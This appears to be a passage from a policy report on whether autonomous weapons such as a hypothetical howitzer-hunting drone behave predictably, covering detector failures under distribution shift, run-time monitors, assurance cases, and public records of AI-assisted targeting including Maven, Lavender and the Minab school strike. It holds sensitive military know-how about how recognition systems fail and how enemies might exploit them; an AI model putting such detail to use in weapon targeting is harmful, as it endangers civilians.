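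## How could a state show predictable behaviour in conditions it has not tested?

Suppose the howitzer drone completes 2,995 test flights without attacking the wrong object. The army then sends it to a region with different tractors, when the fields are a different colour, against gunners who have learned to hide from drones. The officer cannot assume that the test result holds there. More test flights cannot cover every condition, because war produces combinations of terrain, weather, smoke and damage that nobody staged on a range, and the enemy keeps changing what the drone sees. But a state can measure how much worse the drone recognises objects in unfamiliar conditions, and it can build and use the drone so that a mistake does limited harm.

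### What happens when the images change

Distribution shift occurs when the data a system receives in use differ from the data its developers used to train or test it. For example, a network that relies on the surrounding mud to recognise a howitzer may do worse once it snows.

To measure the effect of camouflage, Stein, Eker and colleagues at the Dutch institute TNO trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged (*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, 2026). They scored it by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well a detector finds the vehicles, identifies their type and locates them in the image. The detector scored 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on 303 photographs of camouflaged ones. Most of the camouflaged photographs were close-ups taken from the ground, with the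 vehicles still plainly visible. The difficulty was in telling similar types apart, which a drone meant for only one type of vehicle must be able to do.

Stein and colleagues then used image-editing AI to add camouflage to some of the training photographs. This raised the score on real camouflaged vehicles to 69.9 and did not lower it on uncamouflaged ones. Even crude black bars across the training photographs raised it to 62.6. So developers can prepare a network for a change they expect, but the best method here recovered less than half of the score lost to camouflage.

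A change of viewpoint can reduce a detector's accuracy as much as camouflage can. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, trained a detector on three collections of infrared images taken by drones. It scored 63.3 on new images from the same collections, 50.8 on a fourth collection with similar views, and 25.6 on a fifth taken from much lower. Part of the fall came from the fifth collection being harder. Adding real training images from the two new collections raised the scores to 67.5 and 52.3, so unfamiliarity had lowered the scores by about 17 points on the fourth and 27 on the fifth. An army can rarely collect and label infrared images of a new area before it fights there.

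*Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) tested four detectors, trained on aerial images from elsewhere, on images of Utah. They scored between 50% and 71% on a measure more lenient about position. The researchers then generated artificial Utah images for training, using real images of Utah labelled only for whether they contained a vehicle, and the scores rose to between 67% and 76%. An army could adapt its drone in the same way with fairly little labelling, but the adapted network would be a new version and would need new tests.

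Testers also cannot safely estimate the effect of one condition from that of another that looks similar. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three detectors that search drone images for missing people, simulating nine conditions, including rain, smoke, dust and low light, at three strengths each. Smoke and dust reduced the contrast of the images almost equally, yet on one set of images a detector found 39% of the people in the thickest smoke and only 6% in the thickest dust. On the same set, the detectors missed at most 11% of the people they had found in clear conditions when rain was added, but missed all of them in the dimmest light, which was comparable to dusk. In 300 real night images, the detectors found 2 of 759 people. Vinaykumar and Kamasani call this failure silent, because an operator cannot tell a frame in which the software has missed someone from an empty one.

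None of these experiments involved a weapon, and their scores do not measure the danger to farmers. A detector can lose points by missing howitzers or by mistaking tractors for howitzers, but only the second error endangers farmers. Eker and colleagues even treated all vehicles as one class. The studies show that recognition can deteriorate sharply and unevenly, but not how many more civilian vehicles a drone would attack as a result. Evidence is also limited in related military work. *SULAND v2* (2026) reports that few published studies of software that finds landmines on the surface test it under changed conditions.

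A ministry can at least look for conditions in which a weapon performs badly before the enemy finds them. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) generated 5,453 artificial aerial images covering 304 combinations of scene, season and weather. They used the images to test nine detectors, made by training each of three designs on three image collections. All nine were weak on urban scenes, and seven were weak on industrial scenes. Adding a few thousand real images of the weak scenes to the training data improved eight of the nine, by up to 13 percentage points. When the same number of randomly chosen images was added instead, two of the three designs got worse in most kinds of scene. For the drone, a weakness in towns would be a reason to retrain the network or to forbid its use in towns, where a mistake is most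 likely to kill civilians. But this method can find weaknesses only in the conditions that the testers thought to include.

An enemy is a harder problem than the weather because an enemy who discovers a weakness in the drone will exploit it as often as possible. It may want the drone to miss a real gun or to waste itself on something worthless. The drone could therefore fail far more often in a war than it does on average across natural conditions. A ministry can ask its own specialists to try to deceive the drone. It should learn a lot if they succeed, but failure would show only that these specialists could not do it in the time they had.

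### Limiting the place, the time and the target

Some limits hold even if the network is wrong about everything. If the drone carries one warhead and can release it only inside a square kilometre during a ten-minute window, the worst case is one wrong strike within that area and time. An officer can predict this without knowing the software's error rate. The rolling text's limits on area, duration and number of engagements are therefore the most dependable source of predictability.

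They also reduce what the network has to get right. Suppose the square is empty when the drone arrives, and civilian vehicles enter it at random, once an hour on average. The chance that at least one enters during t hours is 1 − e^(−t), which is about 15% for a ten-minute mission and more than 99.9% for an eight-hour one. Over eight hours, the same drone will almost certainly have to tell a howitzer from a civilian vehicle.

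However, the calculation depends on information about civilians, which may be poor. Vehicles do not arrive at random when villagers flee along one road. The limits also make the drone less useful to the army, since an officer who already knows which square holds the howitzers has less need for a drone that searches. A limit on the type of target is weaker than one on area or time, because the drone usually has to enforce it with the same network whose classifications are in doubt. This limit can still help if it excludes types that civilians also own, such as trucks.

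### Noticing unfamiliar images

The drone could also carry software that compares the current image with the training images and aborts the attack if the two differ too much. Aborting is a reasonable fallback for this drone, since the usual result is that a howitzer is not destroyed that day. It is a worse fallback for a system that defends a ship against missiles, because the missile it fails to stop could hit the ship.

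Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested how well existing tools detect such differences. They trained networks to sort aerial photographs by scene, then tested them on photographs from other collections. One network's accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. Six detection methods that examined one image at a time had AUROC scores between 0.71 and 0.77. AUROC is the chance that a method rates a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one, and guessing would score 0.5.

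When the methods were set to a true-positive rate of 95%, their false-positive rates were between 83% and 88%. If a "positive" is an unfamiliar image, as it would be for an alarm, a drone with this setting would abort on more than four in five ordinary images. An officer would soon ask for a less sensitive setting, and the drone would then attack in more of the conditions that the alarm was supposed to catch.

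Methods that compared groups of 16, 32 or 64 images with the training data generally did better, and more images usually helped. But a drone collecting ten images a second needs more than six seconds to collect 64, and consecutive frames from one flight are so alike that they contain less information than 64 separate photographs. A group comparison might therefore be most useful on the way to the target area, to check whether the landscape and light are unlike those in the training data before the drone starts looking for howitzers.

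Even a perfect alarm of this kind would not reliably detect errors, because the network may misclassify a familiar image or classify a strange one correctly. Decoys are especially difficult because they look like real targets and so may not trigger the alarm. An enemy might also trigger the alarm on purpose to make the drone keep aborting, which would protect the howitzers without endangering the farmers.

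### Overriding the network

A run-time monitor is a separate program that checks the drone's state in flight and can block the network's output. If the network identifies a howitzer and selects it for attack, the drone releases its weapon only if the monitor also confirms that the drone is inside its area, that time remains, and that the operator has not called off the attack. The monitor can be a few simple rules that an engineer can read and test exhaustively, which is impossible for the network.

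The monitor can enforce only conditions that it can measure independently. These include position, time and the number of shots, although jamming may corrupt the position. It could not check that an object is a howitzer without a second recognition system. If two recognisers each mistake 2% of tractors for howitzers and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 0.04% of tractors. If both misidentify the same tractors, that figure remains 2%. Recognisers trained on similar images tend to share weaknesses, so pairing a camera with a different kind of sensor would probably provide a better check than using two cameras.

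*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes something similar for the legal side of a mission. A planner would add machine-readable clauses to an ordinary military order, a "legal interlock" would apply them before the system acts, and in physical systems the hardware would enforce them. The proposal also ties a weapons review to a registered state of the AI model, and lets an unauthorised learning update trigger revocation. This would address the problem that the drone in the field may not be the one the reviewers approved. But the worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone, and the proposal leaves lethal weapons to a later paper. It would also be hard to write "expected civilian harm is not excessive" as a clause that a machine can check.

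### What a mathematical proof can establish

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a stated property for every permitted input, including inputs nobody has tried, so it seems suited to untested conditions. It used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most software.

Formal software verification has recently become much easier. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described work with the firm Theorem in which the company's AI model Claude wrote proofs that 123 open-source software libraries have certain security properties. The proofs concern the compiled code, which is what a computer runs. Claude also discovered bugs that people had missed for years. Smith reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) that the proofs ran to 180 million lines. Nobody has to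 read them all to trust them. Kleppmann (2025) had pointed out in *Prediction* that AI is well suited to this work because a small, separately verified program, the proof checker, rejects any invalid proof, so it does not matter if the model makes things up on the way.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 specific entry points to the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a particular processor and operating system. Within those limits, the programs will finish without crashing or misusing memory.

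A mathematician can formally state that a program never reads memory it does not own, but not that a network outputs "tank" when, and only when, the camera is pointed at a tank, because nobody has a formal definition of the images that show tanks. A more basic problem is that a real tank and a good dummy can produce identical images. A program that receives only the image must give the same answer for both, so it must be wrong about one of them. No proof about the program can change that, because the information needed to tell them apart is in the field.

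Researchers can prove narrower properties of a network, for example that its answer for one particular image will stay the same if every pixel changes by less than a set amount. Such a proof does not show that the answer is correct. It also does not cover larger changes to the image, such as those caused by a net over a gun barrel.

Formal verification is better used on the monitor. A ministry could commission a proof that the release command never goes out when the reported position is outside the permitted area, whatever the network outputs. The proof covers only the reported position, so if the navigation system is wrong by two kilometres, the drone may strike a village even though the proof is valid. Engineers therefore have to use ordinary tests to support the assumption that the reported position is accurate.

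### Many systems at once

A state can learn little about how fifty drones will behave by testing one. If each has a 1% chance of attacking something it should not, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such attack is about 40%. The drones also affect one another. For example, the second drone may have to recognise howitzers through dust from the first drone's strike. Twenty drones form 190 pairs that might interact, and the enemy's autonomous systems, which testers cannot obtain, add more possible interactions. An army can reduce the problem by giving each drone its own area and time, but someone still has to add up the expected civilian harm from all of them.

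### An assurance case for the drone

None of these methods is enough alone, so the ministry needs to combine them and see what is missing. It can do this with an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in stated conditions. The argument starts from a top claim, which is divided into sub-claims until each rests on evidence such as a test result or a design document. Various regulators already promote such cases in certification, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025).

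The best-known method for assuring machine learning comes from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) combines a development process with ready-made patterns of argument. Its six stages cover scope, safety requirements, data, model training, model verification and deployment. For the drone, developers would use the requirements stage to turn "do not attack farmers" into a limit on how often the network may mistake a tractor for a howitzer, and the data stage to check whether the training images contain enough tractors.

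A drone can be dangerous even if its neural network works well. York's later guidance, called SACE, therefore covers the whole system in its environment in eight stages and sits above AMLAS, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends AMLAS to systems that learn by trial and error and repeats its point that a safety argument is meaningful only in relation to the wider system and its context. The US Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook, under which systems are approved for limited tasks first, fits this approach because each approval can have its own narrow safety case.

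Suppose the ministry wants a version of the drone that attacks self-propelled howitzers, which are tracked vehicles with a turret. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* offers a general top claim that a system achieves its intended outcomes within its defined scope and introduces no unacceptable risks during its life. The ministry has to make this claim specific. Its top claim might be that the drone will attack something other than an enemy self-propelled howitzer on fewer than 1 in 1,000 flights when used by day over open farmland, in an area of one square kilometre and for at most ten minutes.

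| Sub-claim | Evidence | How it could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| The drone can attack only once, inside the area and during the ten minutes | Proof of the monitor's code; flights with disturbed navigation | The navigation system reports the wrong position |
| The planners know what civilian traffic to expect | Recent surveillance; a rule for cancelling the mission | Civilians arrive after the last look |
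| In the tested conditions, wrong attacks are rarer than 1 in 1,000 flights | Live trials, with simulation in support | The trials were too alike, or contained too few tractors |
| The mission resembles the tested conditions, or the drone notices that it does not and aborts | Trials in regions, seasons and camouflage kept out of training; attempts at deception by a separate team | The enemy does something new that looks familiar |
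| The operator can cancel the attack, and a lost radio link has the same effect | Tests of the link under jamming | The final seconds are too short for anyone to react |
| The drone in the field is the version that passed | Signed software; a register of approved versions | Someone installs an unapproved update |

All six sub-claims have to hold, so an excellent proof of the first cannot make up for poor evidence on the fourth. Even if the ministry is 95% confident in each, its confidence in all six together may be as low as 70%, because the doubts can add up.

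The fourth is the weakest link. Let p be the chance of a wrong attack in familiar conditions, u the share of missions in unfamiliar ones, d the chance that the drone notices and aborts, and q the chance of a wrong attack if it does not. The overall risk per flight is

(1 − u)p + u(1 − d)q

Suppose the trials have gone very well and p is 0.0005, half the limit. Suppose also that 1 mission in 10 is unfamiliar, and that the drone detects half of these and makes a wrong attack on 5% of those it fails to detect. The risk is then about 0.003, three times the limit, and almost all of it comes from the unfamiliar missions. To meet the limit, the drone would have to detect 89% of the unfamiliar missions. If the enemy changes its methods and 3 missions in 10 become unfamiliar, it would have to detect about 96%. When the single-image methods in Almansour and Tonguz's experiment reached roughly that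 detection rate, they raised false alarms on most ordinary images.

The ministry can measure p, but it can measure d only for the kinds of unfamiliar conditions its testers thought of, and the enemy partly determines u and q. More test flights of the same kind would reduce the first term, which is already small. The ministry would do better to shrink the area, shorten the mission, or require a person to confirm the target whenever the drone's identification is uncertain. Requiring confirmation would mean that some attacks were no longer autonomous, which may be the right conclusion to draw from the exercise.

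### Who could check the case?

The developer wants to sell the drone and the programme office wants to field it, so neither is a good judge of the fourth sub-claim. Someone else has to try to refute the case. But a list of the conditions in which the drone fails would help an enemy, so the ministry has a legitimate reason to keep the best evidence secret, which it could also use as an excuse to avoid scrutiny.

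Vinaykumar and Kamasani dealt with a civilian version of this problem by releasing their tests, so that a rescue agency with one consumer graphics card can run them on any detector it is thinking of buying. They argue that an agency should be able to rerun an audit. A ministry could not publish its test images, but it could give them to a test centre with security clearance and its own budget. The centre would use images and ranges that the developer never sees, and report to someone outside the programme. A parliamentary committee or national auditor with access to secrets could then check whether the centre was free to fail the drone, even without the expertise to repeat its tests.

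An allied state that wants to buy the drone may scrutinise it most closely, because it has its own engineers and terrain and can refuse to buy. It could ask for the assurance case and run trials on farmland that the developer did not choose. The buyer would learn from the trials how the drone behaves there, even if the seller withheld the network's code.

Formal proofs are easier to check than most evidence because an inspector can run the proof checker without trusting whoever wrote the proof. The inspector still needs the code and must agree that the proof establishes the right statement. AI may also help review the argument itself inside a classified network, and *LLMs as Judges* is part of the research on such automated reviews. Such software might flag a sub-claim that lacks evidence, but it could not detect that the testers had left the tractors out of their tests.

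Foreign governments, the ICRC and campaign groups would see much less, and the deleted clause would not have changed that. A ministry could publish the top claim, the kind of evidence behind it and the name of the body that checked it. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the secret file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. This would reveal nothing useful about the drone's weaknesses. But if the drone later struck a tractor, an investigator with access to the file could confirm that it was the version the ministry had relied on, not one improved after the strike.

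## How reliable has AI targeting been in trials and in war?

Outsiders could check a ministry's assurance case against the weapon's record in service, but governments rarely publish these records. The public evidence consists of an official summary about one air-defence system, a few percentages that soldiers and officials gave to reporters, and accounts of accidents. Most of this evidence concerns decision-support systems, which fall outside the Geneva text but can use the same recognition software as LAWS.

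### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented case involves the Patriot, an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can launch missiles at them. In 2003, before machine learning was used in weapons, its software followed programmed rules, so it was not AI in the modern sense. But its operators could let it fire on its own, so it would probably count as a LAWS under the capability test agreed in Geneva.

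Fox News reported that Patriot batteries shot down an American and a British fighter during the invasion of Iraq, killing three crew members. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

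The Patriot did well against real missiles. It engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the Board counted eight successes and one probable success. The error rate for the two shootdowns of friendly aircraft depends on whether they are compared with all coalition flights or only with the targets the batteries fired at. Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights, so the batteries shot down about one aircraft for every 20,000 flights. But if the nine missiles and two aircraft were all the batteries fired at, 18% of their targets were on their own side. The mix of friendly and enemy objects affects this percentage, as it did for the "99% accurate" classifier. The Board estimated that the batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft.

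The Board blamed a combination of weaknesses. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Batteries received so little information from other radars that one could be "very much alone". They also ran largely automatically, with operators whom the army had "trained to trust the system's software". Automatic operation makes sense under heavy missile attack, when people may react too slowly, but it was poorly suited to a war with few missiles and thousands of friendly flights. The Board recommended giving operators more control.

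Even so, the Board often lacked the data to establish exact causes, and its full report is classified. CNAS, a Washington think tank, later cited the shootdowns when it warned that experience with highly automated weapons "has not always been positive".

### Project Maven and human analysts

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, uses image recognition to find objects in drone and satellite pictures. People review the results, so it is a decision-support system. In a comparison that became public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, while analysts working with the army's 18th Airborne Corps did so 84% of the time. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions such as snow.

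These figures come from press reports of military tests and do not include a false-alarm rate. If the howitzer drone performed like Maven, an officer would know that it might miss four howitzers in ten, but not how often it would attack a tractor by mistake. The drop in accuracy in snow is consistent with the laboratory studies of camouflage and unfamiliar views.

Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites an older, higher figure from Defense One, which reported that an early version was about 80% accurate a week after its combat trials began. This doesn't show that Maven got worse, because the early version may have had an easier task. It looked for people, vehicles and types of building in video from one model of drone. The 2024 figures may be out of date, but no newer comparison of this kind seems to be public.

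The comparison also scores software and analysts separately, although Maven is meant to help analysts. If their misses were independent, the two together would find about 94% of objects (1 − 0.40 × 0.16). The real figure would be lower if both tended to miss the same objects, as they might in heavy snow.

### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is an Israeli program that rates people in Gaza by features that supposedly link them to militant groups. Anonymous Israeli intelligence officials described it to The Guardian and +972 Magazine in 2024. According to Nover's summary of their accounts in *Israel's lethal AI*, Lavender marked 37,000 people as potential targets and had a known error rate of 10%. IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* attributes the rate to "internal checks", which suggested that at least 10% of targets had no apparent association with Hamas.

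This 10% is the share of marked people who should not have been on the list. If that rate held for all 37,000, the program wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The rate does not measure how many militants the program missed, and it depends on what the checkers accepted as an association with Hamas.

One officer said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given a phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, whom the military would then bomb at home, Common Dreams reported. A program can therefore correctly identify a phone's owner and still direct a strike at somebody else. Fortune (2024) reported that the military also accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. Those deaths would not count as errors, so Lavender could have contributed to a very high death toll even if it had made no mistakes.

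The Israeli military said that the program's output was only advisory and that people made the key decisions. But +972's sources said a human review could be "a rubber stamp" lasting 20 seconds, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) noted in an opinion article. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The military also called some of the claims put to it "baseless in fact" in a reply excerpted in the AI Incident Database.

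According to the military, Lavender was a decision-support system. But the exception in the Geneva text applies only if personnel have themselves determined the specific target. IBTimes UK reported that reviewers mainly checked that the target was male. If so, they arguably left the choice of target to the software.

### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

In Ukraine, radio jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot during the last part of an attack. Terminal guidance is software that then takes over and keeps the drone flying towards an object the pilot has marked on the screen. Because a person has chosen the specific target, such an attack seems to fall outside the Geneva characterisation, unless the drone can also find targets on its own.

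Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures "less than half". His company has drones at the front, and he had no obvious reason to understate the figure, but it is an estimate and not the result of a published trial. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, reported that in Ukraine, autonomous drones from US start-ups proved error-prone, hard to repair, and easy to stop with fairly basic jamming.

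Claims that AI guidance greatly raises hit rates can mislead. A hit rate usually records whether the drone reached the object the pilot marked, so destroying a tractor that the pilot marked by mistake counts as a hit. Comparisons with manually flown drones can also mislead. If commanders send guided drones against parked vehicles and manual ones against moving vehicles, the guided drones will hit more often even if the software adds nothing.

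### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

By the time the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven had become a much larger system. The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also proposed which unit should strike a target and with what munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

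O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

Accounts differ on what Claude, Anthropic's language model, did inside Maven. The Decoder wrote that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) described a still smaller role, scanning and summarising documents. The US government said in a federal lawsuit that it had also used Grok, a language model from Elon Musk's xAI, to enable strikes on Iran, according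 to *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026).

People approved the strikes in all these accounts, so Maven counts as a decision-support system. But 1,000 targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, and although many people worked in parallel, each review was short. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that this made meaningful human control harder and that "mistakes will be made".

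There is no public error rate for these strikes. According to the Arms Control Association, the White House said that every site hit was a legitimate military target, while news media reported visible destruction of civilian facilities. One of the strikes has received far more scrutiny than the others.

### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the war, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Other death counts are higher.

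Nobody seriously disputes that the intelligence was out of date. Just Security reported that a preliminary American inquiry traced the targeting error to stale data. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and American databases still listed the site as military. By 2017 the school had its own entrances and was walled off from the base. An image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and playground markings.

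The dispute is about how much AI contributed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that human error was more likely. Former military officials told Albergotti that analysts had probably put the compound on a target list that the military built up over decades. They said reviewers would have looked at the target again in the last day or two before the strike, but with only recent images, they had little reason to doubt the listing. Computer vision could have compared old and new images if someone had asked for that. Matviyuk, who had no inside knowledge of the strike, also thought the missiles had simply gone to the coordinates the operators had given them.

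A different emphasis emerged in September, when Bloomberg published an investigation citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. According to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a second-hand summary, these officials described three failures:

- An analyst had noticed the changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database.
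- The Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by roughly 90%. The team at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, had gone from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site.
- Personnel relied on Maven to do in minutes what had once taken hours, and some of them reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It did not.

IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) listed reliance on Palantir's system alongside outdated intelligence and reduced staffing, although headlines, including its own, said the Pentagon "blames" AI. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) said sources had told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.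 This need not contradict the account Albergotti heard, because software that draws on an old target list can recommend whatever mistakes are on it.

Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, however, it added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. Some CENTCOM personnel thought they already had this kind of check. The new function shows that Palantir could build one, but does not prove that the earlier version was defective.

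Whether Maven failed depends on what it was supposed to do. It may have worked as designed if its function was to organise the data it received, but it failed badly if its function was to help people avoid unlawful targets. More importantly, some of its users reportedly expected it to do something it did not do, so they could not predict its behaviour in the sense that matters most to an officer. Better image recognition would not have corrected their expectation.

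The inquiry that could settle some of this was still unreleased on 26 November, according to O'Connor. A general from outside CENTCOM led it, and lawmakers said that CENTCOM had held the report since April, according to CNN's account in the Egypt Independent. An official told CNN that the delay came from a need to examine failures going back years, KEYT reported. In July, lawmakers demanded the findings, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported for Reuters in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In a letter released by Senator Schiff's office (2026), they asked about target validation, databases that could not exchange information, and technical safeguards. In October, Bloomberg reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers were holding the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab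 School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

### Anthropic's warning and the Pentagon's response

Early in 2026, Anthropic said that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The company already supplied Claude to the US military, but its terms of use ruled out such weapons. The Pentagon responded by calling Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before given an American company, according to Gizmodo.

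The label affected Anthropic's business with the government but did not show that its engineering claim was wrong. Others shared the company's view at the time. Albergotti, whose article defended AI against blame for Minab, also wrote in March that language models were not yet capable of making autonomous targeting decisions.

Anthropic was judging its own kind of product, and its statement deserves some weight because the company was arguing against a possible sale. But Anthropic gave no error rate for any targeting task. Its statement also concerned general-purpose models, whereas the howitzer drone uses a small network that does only one thing. Either kind of model might be reliable enough for a narrow mission when the other is not.

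Models have improved a great deal since then, so the statement may be out of date. But the results of Rabanser and colleagues are a reason not to assume that reliability has improved as much. There seems to be no public test of a newer model on a targeting task, though the Pentagon may have run such tests in secret.

### Do people make more mistakes?

People have made terrible targeting errors without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel, as O'Connor recalls. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) adds two American strikes. One hit a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 and killed at least 42 people. The other, in 2021, targeted people the military had misidentified and killed ten civilians.

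Machines do not panic or get tired, and they can check far more information than a person can in the same time. Albergotti argues that AI would be unlikely to make the Minab error, because a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which sometimes cause horrific accidents but have fewer fatal ones overall, and suggests that autonomous weapons might also be safer on the whole. Russia made a similar claim at the preparatory meeting in September.

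The argument is plausible for particular tasks, such as comparing two satellite images of a building, which is tedious work that software does well without needing control of a weapon. This supports using AI to help people make decisions, but it offers little support for a drone that attacks whatever it recognises. In the 2024 Maven comparison, the analysts did better than the software, although they were presumably not under fire.

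The comparison with cars is also weaker than it looks, because no army has published a record for its weapons or its soldiers comparable to the one for driverless taxis. Researchers could show that those taxis cause fewer injuries than human drivers because the companies log every mile and a human benchmark exists for similar roads.

Even if AI made each strike safer, total harm could rise because it also lets an army strike more often. Suppose software cuts the risk of a wrong strike by 30%, but the army carries out three times as many. The expected number of wrong strikes then more than doubles, since 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. Albergotti concedes this, warning that automation could "make deadly errors at scale".

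Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, thinks checking the result matters more than whether a human or a machine produced it. In Lewis's experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. Lewis told O'Connor that AI that merely copies existing military tasks "can speed up that type of error". Militaries could ask for software that tests assumptions instead, but Lewis says they rarely do.

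### Missing denominators and mixed causes

| Case | Kind of system | Published figure | Who supplied it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | Probably a LAWS | 2 friendly aircraft shot down in 41,000 flights | Defense Science Board | Exact causes; the full report |
| Maven, 2024 | Decision support | 60% of objects identified; analysts 84% | US military, through reporters | False alarms |
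| Lavender | Decision support, though disputed | 10% of marked people wrongly marked | Anonymous Israeli officials | Militants missed; people hit in place of a target |
| Terminal guidance in Ukraine | Depends on the drone | "Less than half" captured | A drone manufacturer | Number of attempts; wrongly marked targets |
| Maven in Iran, 2026 | Decision support | No error rate | None | Wrong strikes other than Minab |

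These figures cannot be ranked because each measures something different. The Maven figure of 60% and the Lavender figure of 10%, for example, describe different kinds of error. None of the figures gives the rate of wrong attacks by a LAWS in stated conditions, which an officer with the howitzer drone would need to know.

For Iran, there is at least a count of strikes, 13,500, but there is no public count of errors. The one well-known error, the strike on Minab, drew attention because it killed more than a hundred children in a town. A missile that hits an empty barn, or a lorry driver on a remote road, may never be reported. The true error rate could therefore be many times higher than the roughly 0.007% implied by one error in 13,500 strikes, and only the military has the records to find out.

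Secrecy hides successes as well as failures. If an army's software regularly stopped its officers from bombing schools, the army might keep that secret to avoid revealing how the software works. The public record contains the failures that were too large to hide and the figures that somebody chose to disclose, so it is not necessarily biased against AI.

Accidents with several causes make it hard to judge any one component. Suppose an analyst with time to look, a civilian-harm team and a piece of software each independently catch 90% of out-of-date targets. One such target in a thousand gets past all three. If a ministry then cuts the team and rushes the analyst until neither catches anything, one in ten gets through. The software is as good as before, but its misses lead to wrong strikes a hundred times as often. An investigator could reasonably blame the software, the staff cuts or the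 haste.

A military could estimate its error rate by investigating a random sample of its strikes. Its investigators could pick 299 of the 13,500 at random, including ones nobody complained about, and establish what each had hit. If all 299 had hit lawful targets, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the 13,500 had hit unlawful targets.

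## Which existing laws and national policies already require testing?

Several rules of war make sense only if somebody has found out what a weapon does before using it. Some governments have also written testing into their own policies, including the United States, which asked to delete the clause. No treaty requires an army to sample its strikes at random and publish the results.

### What treaty law presupposes

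Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions has more than 170 parties. Three of its articles are relevant to testing, although none mentions it.

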